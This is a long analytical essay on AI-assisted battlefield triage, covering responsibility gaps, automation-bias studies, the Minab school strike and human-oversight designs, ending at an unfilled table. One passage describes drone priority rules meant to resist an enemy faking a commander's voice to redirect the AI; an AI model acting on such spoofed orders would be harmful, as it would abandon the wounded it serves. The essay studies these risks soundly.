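Whether there is a gap in the helicopter case depends on why the algorithm chose the rifleman. In one version, the faithful choice, an officer set the affiliation target at 0.8, so the software favoured the medic's own unit as intended. In the other, the misreading, the officer set the target at 0.3, which should have given the seat to the allied soldier, but the language model misread an abbreviation in the casualty report and swapped the two ratings. The rifleman then got the seat because his rating became 0.1, which is closer to the target than the allied soldier's 0.9.

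| Person | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which attributes count, how they combine with medical urgency, and what the software does with an unclear report | That a high affiliation target would favour the home unit, and that the model would misread some reports |
| Person whose values the software copies | Their own answers to the test scenarios | Little about this patrol, unless someone explained how the army would use the answers |
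| Medic | Whether to follow the ranking, if the army allows a choice and there is time | That software can be wrong, but perhaps nothing about how it produced this ranking |
| Commander | Whether the patrol uses the software, with which target and with how much authority | Whatever the test results showed, and how rushed the medic would be |
| Purchaser | Which tests the software must pass and whether it has an override | The error rate in tests, and the conditions that nobody had tested |

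The faithful choice leaves hardly any gap in responsibility. The officer who chose 0.8 and the developers who let affiliation into the calculation could both foresee that the home unit would get priority in close cases. They also had reason to know that this would breach Article 12's rule on the order of treatment. The more closely ITM copies a known person, the harder it is for anyone to claim that they could not have known what it would choose.

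The misreading is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Nobody wanted the swap or could have predicted it for this patrol, but the developer, the commander and the purchaser all had reason to expect that the model would misread some reports.

Sparrow's argument includes no one like the person whose values the software copies. A surgeon may have answered the questions in a classroom years earlier, and having their priorities copied gives them no control over the software. If the developers pooled several experts' answers, it may be impossible to say whose priorities decided the case. In DARPA's other imagined use, the field-hospital commander would also be the person copied, which makes it easier to accept DARPA's view that the commander would probably bear responsibility.

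So many people are involved that each can blame another. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, lists the likely excuses. Designers say that they built only an early framework, data scientists that they chose the best metrics, managers that they relied on expert advice, and operators that the system acted by itself. Even if all of these excuses are true, several of the people offering them could still have done their jobs badly. Kiener (2025) accordingly argues that there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

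### Whoever presses start

A simpler answer is to hold responsible whoever activated the machine. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs without people once someone presses a button to begin each cycle. Normally the factory builds the car in the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute out of other parts. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to do this. They ran a program that allowed them to adapt, and they could not refuse to start, whereas a complex living creature can refuse to act on a stimulus.

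This may be a good reason not to blame the robots, but it does not show that the person at the button is to blame. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold this person entirely responsible for something they could not foresee or control. A medic who opens the triage app has pressed the button in the same sense, but cannot tell from doing so that the model has misread an abbreviation. In the faithful choice, the officer is responsible for choosing the target of 0.8, no matter who later switches on the tablet.

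### Commanders and people they cannot predict

Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates whose actions they cannot predict. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when negligence causes a collision involving the ship. The navy removes the captain anyway, because a captain's job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision.

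Filler argues that any responsibility gap exists because institutions choose to leave one, not because AI inherently creates it. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to foresee the effects of their weapons as far as they reasonably can, so Filler argues that they must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but Filler treats it as part of what makes the commander blameworthy. Similarly, a driver who sets off with brakes that nobody has checked is to blame if they fail, even though the driver could not have predicted where that would happen.

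This is the best reply to the gap argument, and it covers many versions of the misreading. If nobody had tested the software on reports from allied units, the purchaser should not have bought it for joint operations and the commander should not have sent it on this patrol. Both would then be to blame, even though neither could have foreseen this particular swap. The reply would also apply to Sparrow's child soldiers, since a commander who sends children into battle is to blame for sending them, whatever they then do.

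It does not cover every case. Suppose the army tested the software thoroughly, found that it misread one report in 500, and reasonably judged that this was better than the medics managed alone. The software then misreads the allied soldier's report. The commander took a defensible risk, much as an artillery officer does, and it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. The navy might still remove the commander, partly to keep other commanders careful, but Sparrow would object that this punishes an officer for something outside the officer's control. An officer who accepted command on those terms would have less reason to complain, but would not be morally guilty just because the penalty was fair.

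If a sailor falls asleep on watch, the sailor and the captain can share the blame. Nobody can blame software for an equivalent mistake, so the commander or the people who supplied the software must answer for all of it.

### Responsibility for leaving a gap

Sometimes someone is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for a bad outcome. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) express this idea mathematically. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and factories A and B have 20 kilograms each. Factory A decides first, and factory B knows what A has done.

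If A dumps its pollutant, the fish die and neither factory meets the definition. B could not save the fish once A had acted, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped its own pollutant. But A could have avoided this gap by holding back. B alone would then have decided whether the fish lived, and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order" responsible. They prove that if *n* agents act once each, one after another, at least one of them is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

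A purchaser who orders triage software without an override is in a similar position to factory A. The purchaser could have insisted on an override, which would have let the medic prevent the mistake and give the allied soldier the seat, though the medic might not have used it.

However, the definition requires the power to prevent an outcome but not knowledge of it, so a medic with an override would count as responsible even if nothing on the screen suggested an error. A purchaser could then escape second-order responsibility simply by adding an override button. The theorem also does not guarantee that the responsible agent is human. If the algorithm is one of the *n* agents, it may be the responsible one.

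### Does every death need someone to blame?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as two possibilities. If people can trace the outcome to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine cannot fittingly be blamed, then nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

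One of Matthias's own examples supports this. A NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost. If people can accept this for a Mars vehicle, perhaps they can accept it for the one misread report in 500.

Tigard is right that the lack of a culprit does not justify blaming an innocent person. But a bereaved family may instead be objecting that the army arranged matters so that no one would have to answer to them, and that complaint is against the people who made the arrangement. The two sides may also disagree about responsibility in general. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute with a much older one about how much reactions such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility.

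Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some of them are welcome. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Triage is perhaps the standard example. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that moral conflicts do not disappear when someone resolves them. Someone who has their wedding date wrong gives up the false belief after checking a calendar, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a fellowship in New York may go on wishing for New York. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels the duty to the other afterwards.

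People cope with such choices by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Self-deception is fragile, and taking responsibility can mean years of guilt, as well as blame from people who would have chosen differently. Handing the choice to another person moves the distress to them. Danaher gives the example of content moderators, who view disturbing material so that other social media users do not have to. Today's machines feel no such distress, so delegating to one would spare everybody, but only if people do not then blame whoever delegated the choice.

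Danaher limits the argument to truly tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable, and warns against delegating so often that people lose the ability to decide for themselves. Even so, the case for sparing people such choices seems to fit the medic on the patrol, who may otherwise spend a lifetime remembering the soldier left behind.

But if the chances are equal, drawing lots would spare the medic just as well and would favour neither soldier. Danaher considers lotteries and replies that people often want a decision that weighs the competing values. That is true when the cases differ, but then someone has to decide how much each value counts. An officer who sets affiliation at 0.8 has made the tragic choice in advance for every pair of casualties the patrol will meet. Danaher's model for harmless delegation is an arbitrator, who brings independent judgement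 to a dispute, whereas an aligned algorithm is designed to reproduce the judgement of the person it copies.

Danaher concedes that algorithms can make these trade-offs more visible, which increases the burden on the people who set them. One proposed solution is to build some systems so that nobody can see how they balance the values. With ITM, DARPA is trying to do roughly the opposite by measuring attributes and matching them to a numerical target. This might spare the medic some distress, but the officer who chose the target would have to defend it.

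The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher answers that nobody should be blamed for how a dilemma without a good solution is resolved, even when a human resolves it. This seems right, but it weakens the case for using a machine, because the army could instead tell its medics that they will not be blamed for an honest choice between equal casualties. Danaher wants a machine as well because he thinks habits of blame are hard to break and machines might help.

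None of this excuses the misreading, which was an ordinary mistake about a question that had a right answer. An army could still try to avoid an inquiry by presenting it as a tragic choice. Danaher sees this danger and wants people to discuss openly whether the choice is truly tragic before anyone delegates it. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, expected to keep arguing for closing such responsibility gaps, though with more nuance.

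### The nearest person takes the blame

People who want a culprit may pick the person closest to the machine. As Longo explains, Elish (2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" in which the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for failures that many others helped to cause, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher gives the example of people who use automated cars but have no say in how they work. Crootof recalls an argument for leaving the steering wheel out of fully driverless cars, because after a fatal crash a passenger with a wheel might feel guilty for not using it, even though no human could have reacted in time.

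The medic in the helicopter case is in this position. If the tablet requires someone to approve its ranking, the medic will be on record as having approved the flight that had no seat for the allied soldier. Longo, drawing on earlier research, lists what a supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A medic who sees only a ranking has the power but not the knowledge, and people tend to defer to machines anyway. Sparrow raised a similar doubt about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the mark is wrong and the pilot shoots, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

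Senior officers have an interest in leaving the blame with people lower down. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders treat a decision as clean because it has passed through enough software and procedure. They can then say they knew too little about the system to be held responsible for it, leaving their subordinates to answer for its results.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but software had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, so some participants could select all six and others only four, two or one. The correct action was available on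 each of the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. The participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they felt.

People with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Participants' ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups, so the one-action group did not shift responsibility to the developer. All the groups could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting everything could not save the drone.

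On the last flight, participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than those with one, but they felt more responsible. Having buttons to choose from may have been enough to make them feel this way. But the one-action group had also made better decisions on the earlier flights, so the others may have felt more responsible because they had made more mistakes. Participants rated their responsibility only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

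The participants were also probably not experienced drone operators, and nobody was in danger. The result is still worrying for anyone designing a triage tablet. A screen that offers the medic a single name to approve may make the medic feel like a bystander. Adding a second name may restore the feeling of responsibility without telling the medic anything new about either soldier, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much blame the medic deserves. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible.

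### Blame, liability and explanation

"Who is responsible?" can mean who deserves moral blame, who is legally liable, or who owes the family an explanation, and the answers can differ. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the one misread report in 500, but the state could still compensate the family, and an officer could meet them to explain what went wrong.

Legal liability may be the hardest of the three to obtain. Crootof wrote *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* in a personal capacity while a visiting scholar at DARPA. The paper observes that the agency's programme managers greatly influence new military technology but have no legal liability for their design choices. Crootof thinks this is correct, because they are too far removed from any eventual harm and do not intend it. Nobody is criminally liable for an accident in war without wilful action, and a state is responsible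 only if it has broken international humanitarian law. Crootof opposes stretching criminal law to cover negligent commanders and proposes compensation for all civilians harmed in war.

The allied soldier is not a civilian, so that scheme would not help the family. The family might have a better legal case after the faithful choice than after the misreading, because giving someone the seat for a reason that Article 12 excludes breaches the law, while an honest mistake about an abbreviation may not.

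Keeping records helps most with explanation. A good log would include the casualty report, the two ratings, the affiliation target, who set it, and how long the medic had to respond. Investigators could then tell the faithful choice from the misreading in a few minutes. Filler points out that people under stress leave no such record of their thinking, so in this respect software may be easier to investigate than a medic. But even if the log included the model's written reasoning, it might not explain why the model swapped the ratings.

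Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for that output. A log can be used as evidence in a trial or a compensation claim, but only if a law allows the case to be brought. The log may also show that nobody could have known about the error, in which case nobody would be held responsible. Longo adds that explanations do little good unless someone has the authority to review the decision and correct it.

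It also matters whose actions the army records. A tablet can store when the medic pressed "approve", but it will not store the meeting at which the purchaser agreed to skip a test, or the commander's reasons for taking the software on a joint patrol. If the army keeps only the tablet's log, most of the evidence will be about the medic. Longo proposes matching records to roles, with test documents for the engineers, intervention records for the operators and authorisation procedures for the commanders.

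## Do people under time pressure check what the algorithm tells them?

Speaking to Proto in 2022, Sara Gerke warned about automation bias in emergencies and asked whether a medic who disagreed with ITM's triage tool would have to follow it anyway. If so, checking its advice would be pointless. If medics may overrule the tool, that freedom protects patients only when they notice that the tool is wrong. In experiments, many people fail to notice, or notice and follow the advice anyway. Military training may help, but people who distrust a tool can do as much harm by rejecting its good advice.

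### Acting on bad advice and missing what the machine misses

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. Following a machine can therefore be sensible, as when a medic who is right 80% of the time follows a tool that is right 99% of the time. The medic shows automation bias when they could tell that one of the tool's rankings is wrong but don't check, or check and give too little weight to what they find.

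The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice. For example, the tablet ranks the rifleman first, and the medic loads him even though the allied soldier's lips have turned blue. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A third soldier might be walking and talking, the software raises no alarm, and the medic misses the internal bleeding. Investigators will have more trouble with errors of omission, because the tablet's log will show which ranking the medic approved but not that the medic skipped an examination.

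Urgency makes both errors more likely because checking takes time. To check the ranking, the medic has to examine both wounds again, and someone else may need a tourniquet in those two minutes. A heavy workload has a similar effect. With twenty casualties, the software is useful because the medic doesn't have to assess everyone from scratch. Horowitz and Kahn consider the effects of time limits and difficult tasks so well established that they proposed no new hypotheses about them.

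An algorithm's good record can also make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A medic who has checked 200 rankings and found them all correct has learned that checking is a waste of effort, and sees no reason to treat the 201st differently.

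Some tools give the user very little to check. Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, describe a model, built with data from 2,809 trauma patients, that predicts up to 15 minutes ahead who will need a life-saving intervention. A patient who will soon collapse may look well now, so a medic who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the prediction is mistaken or the patient has yet to deteriorate.

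### From cockpits to decisions to kill

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the classic experiment in 1999, with students in a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the researchers told the students that the instruments were never wrong. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When it recommended something that the instruments in front of them contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases.

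Holbrook and colleagues (2024) gave participants a fictional scenario with higher stakes. People saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%.

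This is less damning than the flight-simulator result, because participants could not look at the marked image again and had no reason to suspect that the robot was guessing. It is often reasonable to accept a second opinion when your memory is hazy. Still, the experiment shows how easily a robot that is only guessing can change people's minds about killing when they can't check its advice.

Horowitz and Kahn tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they completed ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst,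 and could then change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

Reliance on the AI varied with people's knowledge and experience of the technology. Those with the least were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little were the most inclined to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

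The survey did not test whether training moves people along the same curve. If it does, a half-day introduction to a triage tool could leave a medic more likely to trust the tool too much than no introduction would. The evidence about experts is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

#### Cadets against civilians

The most direct recent evidence about soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who in May 2025 gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

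The civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of these rounds. That figure appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in about half of them, the civilians followed wrong advice roughly 18% of the time they received it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the adviser.

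Cadets also changed their answers less often overall. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while a later comparison gives 6.5% and 11.6%. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians were much more likely to agree than disagree.

The result is hard to interpret because the cadets were better at the task to begin with. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have switched less often because they were good at recognising aircraft, not because West Point had taught them about AI. The comparison of switching rates does not adjust for this, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.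 If skill explains it, an army might do better to train medics thoroughly in triage before teaching them about software.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Outside the laboratory, such a description would be worth heeding only if somebody had run the right tests. Software that the army had tested thoroughly on reports from its own units could still misread one from an allied unit, and a medic who had learned to respect testing would have less reason to suspect a mistake.

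None of this isolates the effect of time pressure on people receiving advice. Everyone in the aircraft task had a time limit, and the researchers varied that limit together with how much of the aircraft was visible. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably reduced automation bias. In battlefield triage, a medic whose tablet displays a ranking straight away may never form an independent view.

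ITM's trials do not fill the gap, because they asked whom medics would trust and not how often a medic would catch a mistake.

### When a human check makes the result worse

A simple formula shows how much the checking has to achieve. Suppose the software is right with probability *p*. When it is right, the medic keeps its advice with probability *k*. When it is wrong, the medic corrects it with probability *c*. The medic and the software together then reach the right decision with probability

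*pk* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

A medic's correct decisions include the good rankings they keep and the bad ones they correct. In an invented example, software produces 1,000 rankings and gets 90% of them right. A rushed medic keeps 95% of the 900 good rankings and corrects 20% of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 875 correct decisions (855 + 20). The army would have got 25 more right by letting the software decide alone. An attentive medic who keeps as many good rankings but corrects 70% of the bad ones gets 925 right.

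| Medic | Keeps good advice (*k*) | Corrects bad advice (*c*) | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 900 |
| Rushed | 0.95 | 0.20 | 875 |
| Attentive | 0.95 | 0.70 | 925 |
| Suspicious | 0.80 | 0.70 | 790 |

The rushed medic and the attentive one both reject 45 good rankings, so a medic has to correct more than 45 of the 100 bad ones for the review to do more good than harm. Reviewing the software's advice therefore helps only if the medic can tell good advice from bad well enough. A medic who merely overrides the software now and then will usually make things worse.

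The more accurate the software, the harder it is for anyone to improve on it. If it is right 99% of the time, it produces 10 bad rankings in 1,000. A medic who keeps 95% of the good rankings will discard about 50 of them, which is a bigger loss than she could make up by correcting all 10 bad ones. Michael Pinsky, a professor of critical care medicine, told Proto about a tool that predicts which emergency patients will stay stable and is right 80% of the time. With the rushed medic's figures, review would leave its accuracy at exactly 80%.

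The army may still have reason to keep the medic, because the formula counts every mistake equally. A medic who misses small errors but catches the ones that would kill somebody may be worth having even if fewer decisions are right overall. Whether the software helps patients also depends on how the medic would do without it. If the rushed medic would be right only 800 times working alone, then 875 is an improvement, even though the software alone would do better still.

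The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer, which is true of a misread casualty report but not of the choices that DARPA calls difficult. It leaves out errors of omission too, because when the machine gives no advice, the medic has nothing to keep or correct.

### Rejecting good advice

The suspicious medic in the table catches as many bad rankings as the attentive one but does worse than the medic who approves everything. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Kahn and colleagues consider it potentially as harmful as automation bias. Their example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, misjudged it and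 overrode the system.

Stress can evidently make people more or less likely to rely on an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of reliance, the Patriot air-defence missile, which was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its operators' established practice was to leave it on its automatic settings.

Horowitz and Kahn also cite research showing that people lose trust in a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. As a result, a medic might always trust the software either too much or too little. For example, the medic might stop checking after 200 correct rankings, then see the software make one bad mistake and spend the next month overruling it when it is right, even though its accuracy has not changed.

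A general warning to be careful with AI may not help. Medics who become more suspicious of all its advice will correct more of the bad rankings but also discard more of the good ones, and if the software is usually right, there are far more good ones to discard. To correct more bad rankings without losing good ones, medics need a way to recognise which rankings are likely to be wrong.

### Training and screen design

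Governments have mostly relied on training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to reduce automation bias by training personnel to understand the limits of these systems. The West Point results are consistent with this approach, but they do not separate the effect of what the cadets learned about AI from the effect of their skill at the task.

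Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, according to which the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

To verify the algorithm's ranking independently on a battlefield, a medic would need information other than the algorithm's own account. The tablet could display each soldier's pulse and oxygen level beside the ranking, with the time of each measurement, so that the medic could spot an outdated reading. It could also ask for the medic's choice before showing the software's. That would at least ensure that the medic had formed a view, although Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most abandoned their answers. Either measure would take some of the two minutes.

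An algorithm's explanation helps only if the user reads it. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to sort claims about food into facts and myths, with optional advice from ChatGPT that was wrong on four claims out of ten. People who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to ask for the AI's verdict, spent less time on its explanation and reported relying on the AI more. Judging food myths is very different from triage, and the study found only a correlation. But if almost anyone would want to hand over the choice between two wounded soldiers, as Danaher's argument for delegation supposes, more medics than usual may behave this way.

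Writing about trauma care, Bignami and colleagues recommend similar precautions: human supervision, regular audits, clear margins of uncertainty and better training for clinicians. They also warn that most AI tools for trauma are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Few people have therefore had the chance to find out whether the precautions work on real casualties. An army could learn a good deal by planting wrong rankings in its exercises and counting how many the medics catch and how many correct rankings they reject.

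### The school in Minab

The gravest recent case in this debate concerns targeting. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission gave the same total, attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

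American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry in late November. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials.

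Their accounts largely agree about the records. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that satellite images had for years shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody entered the change in the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, likewise describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information.

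The AI's role is disputed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. An internet search would have turned up the school, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

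In September, Bloomberg reported an account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven included the school's site among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted such recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that investigators identified. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

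The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but automation bias affects people who make final decisions, so it could still have played a part. The March and September accounts are also easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because one explains how the error got into the records and the other explains why nobody caught it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify a failure it did not create.

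It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The compound might have been bombed anyway if it was already on the military's target list, as Albergotti's sources thought likely. Nobody has shown publicly that the reviewers would have looked harder at the same recommendation from a human analyst. The Pentagon's report could help settle this if it records how long each reviewer spent on the compound and what they looked at.

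More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Reviewers who compared Maven's recommendation with the database behind it would have found that the two matched, however long they took. In the formula's terms, their chance of correcting the error would have been close to zero, because their check relied on the same outdated entry as the recommendation. They would have needed a recent satellite image or a list of local schools to catch the error.

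Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said an AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm. However, Lawfare notes that a 2022 Pentagon plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk.

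Others put more weight on the pace. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress in September made the related argument that human approval may not amount to human control.

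Unlike the people who reviewed the Minab target, a medic has the patient present and can take a pulse instead of consulting the records that the software used. But the medic has less choice about the deadline, which depends on the wounds and the helicopter. The compound at Minab had been in the files for years, and the hurry came from a plan to hit a great many targets in one day. Armies could create the same kind of hurry in triage. If they use the software to let one medic handle thirty casualties instead of ten, the time it saves will go to the other twenty, and the medic will have no more time than before to check any of its rankings.

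## Does keeping a human in charge answer the objections?

Defenders of triage software respond to all these objections by saying that the software informs or recommends and a trained person decides. They argue that if the medic can examine both soldiers, reject the tablet's ranking and give the allied soldier the seat, the army has delegated nothing, and authority and blame stay where they were. This is convincing for systems that leave the decision to a medic with the time and knowledge to make it. It does not fit ITM well, because DARPA set out to learn when people would let an algorithm decide.

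### A drone that reports to a medic

Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, give a careful version of the reply that a human stays in charge. They work on ATRACT, a British university project to build a drone that helps frontline medics. The drone uses thermal and ordinary cameras to look for wounded soldiers, and it collects their vital signs. AI models estimate how badly each soldier is hurt, and the results go to the medic and a command post. The medic decides whom to treat first and whom to evacuate. Under the framework, the drone must never authorise or carry out a life-or-death clinical action by itself.

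A medic could gain a good deal from this and still make the decision. The drone would shorten the search for casualties under fire, and it might show that the allied soldier's pulse had been climbing for ten minutes. It would not need information about how the medic feels about their own unit. If the allied soldier died, an inquiry could ask the medic what they saw and why they chose as they did, as it could without a drone.

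The project's engineers also work through an ethics checklist. They first fill in a short scored list to confirm that the design meets basic requirements, then explain their reasoning in written answers to longer questions. The checklist requires them to record where the data came from and how the system reaches its recommendations.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Medics may rely on the drone too much or too little, and automation may gradually displace their judgement. The framework does not cover later generations of triage drone, which will probably make more decisions themselves, perhaps all of them. The drone had not been tested when they wrote, and this version will never go into service, so there is no evidence yet of how medics would behave with it.

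One safeguard proposed in the framework, a set of priority rules that no instruction can override, could also limit the medic's authority. The rules are meant to protect against an enemy who fakes a commander's voice and orders the drone to ignore some of the wounded. The medic loses little if the rules govern only where the drone flies, but would have to work around them if they also fix the order in which casualties appear on the medic's screen.

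DARPA's Triage Challenge follows a similar division of labour. In Tech Briefs' video *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, the narrator promises "rigorously testing and keeping humans in the loop". Medics first worked with the competing teams at a special event in 2025, which DARPA (2025) described as providing decision support to first responders. The final took place in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won $1.5 million with drones and four-legged Spot robots.

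DARPA's scoring rules awarded 25% of the marks for how well the machines located casualties and 25% for how well they made the first triage classification. Medics' success in treating the severely injured in time counted for 20%, and choosing the right people for evacuation counted for 30%. The machines therefore do the first sorting, and medics are likely to go first to the casualties the machines rate as urgent.

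This matters because the robots miss some wounds. One participant in the video explains that a medic will roll a casualty over and feel for blood on the back, which the robots cannot do. The medic decides everything about a soldier's treatment except when it begins, so if a robot classes a soldier with a hidden back wound as a minor case, the medic who would have found the wound may arrive too late.

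### How the description of ITM has changed

ITM's builders now describe it in much the same terms as ATRACT. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (August 2026) presents the company's work on the programme as a model for healthcare and advises hospitals and other organisations to choose AI that a human can always override.

| Date | Source | Description | Use it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
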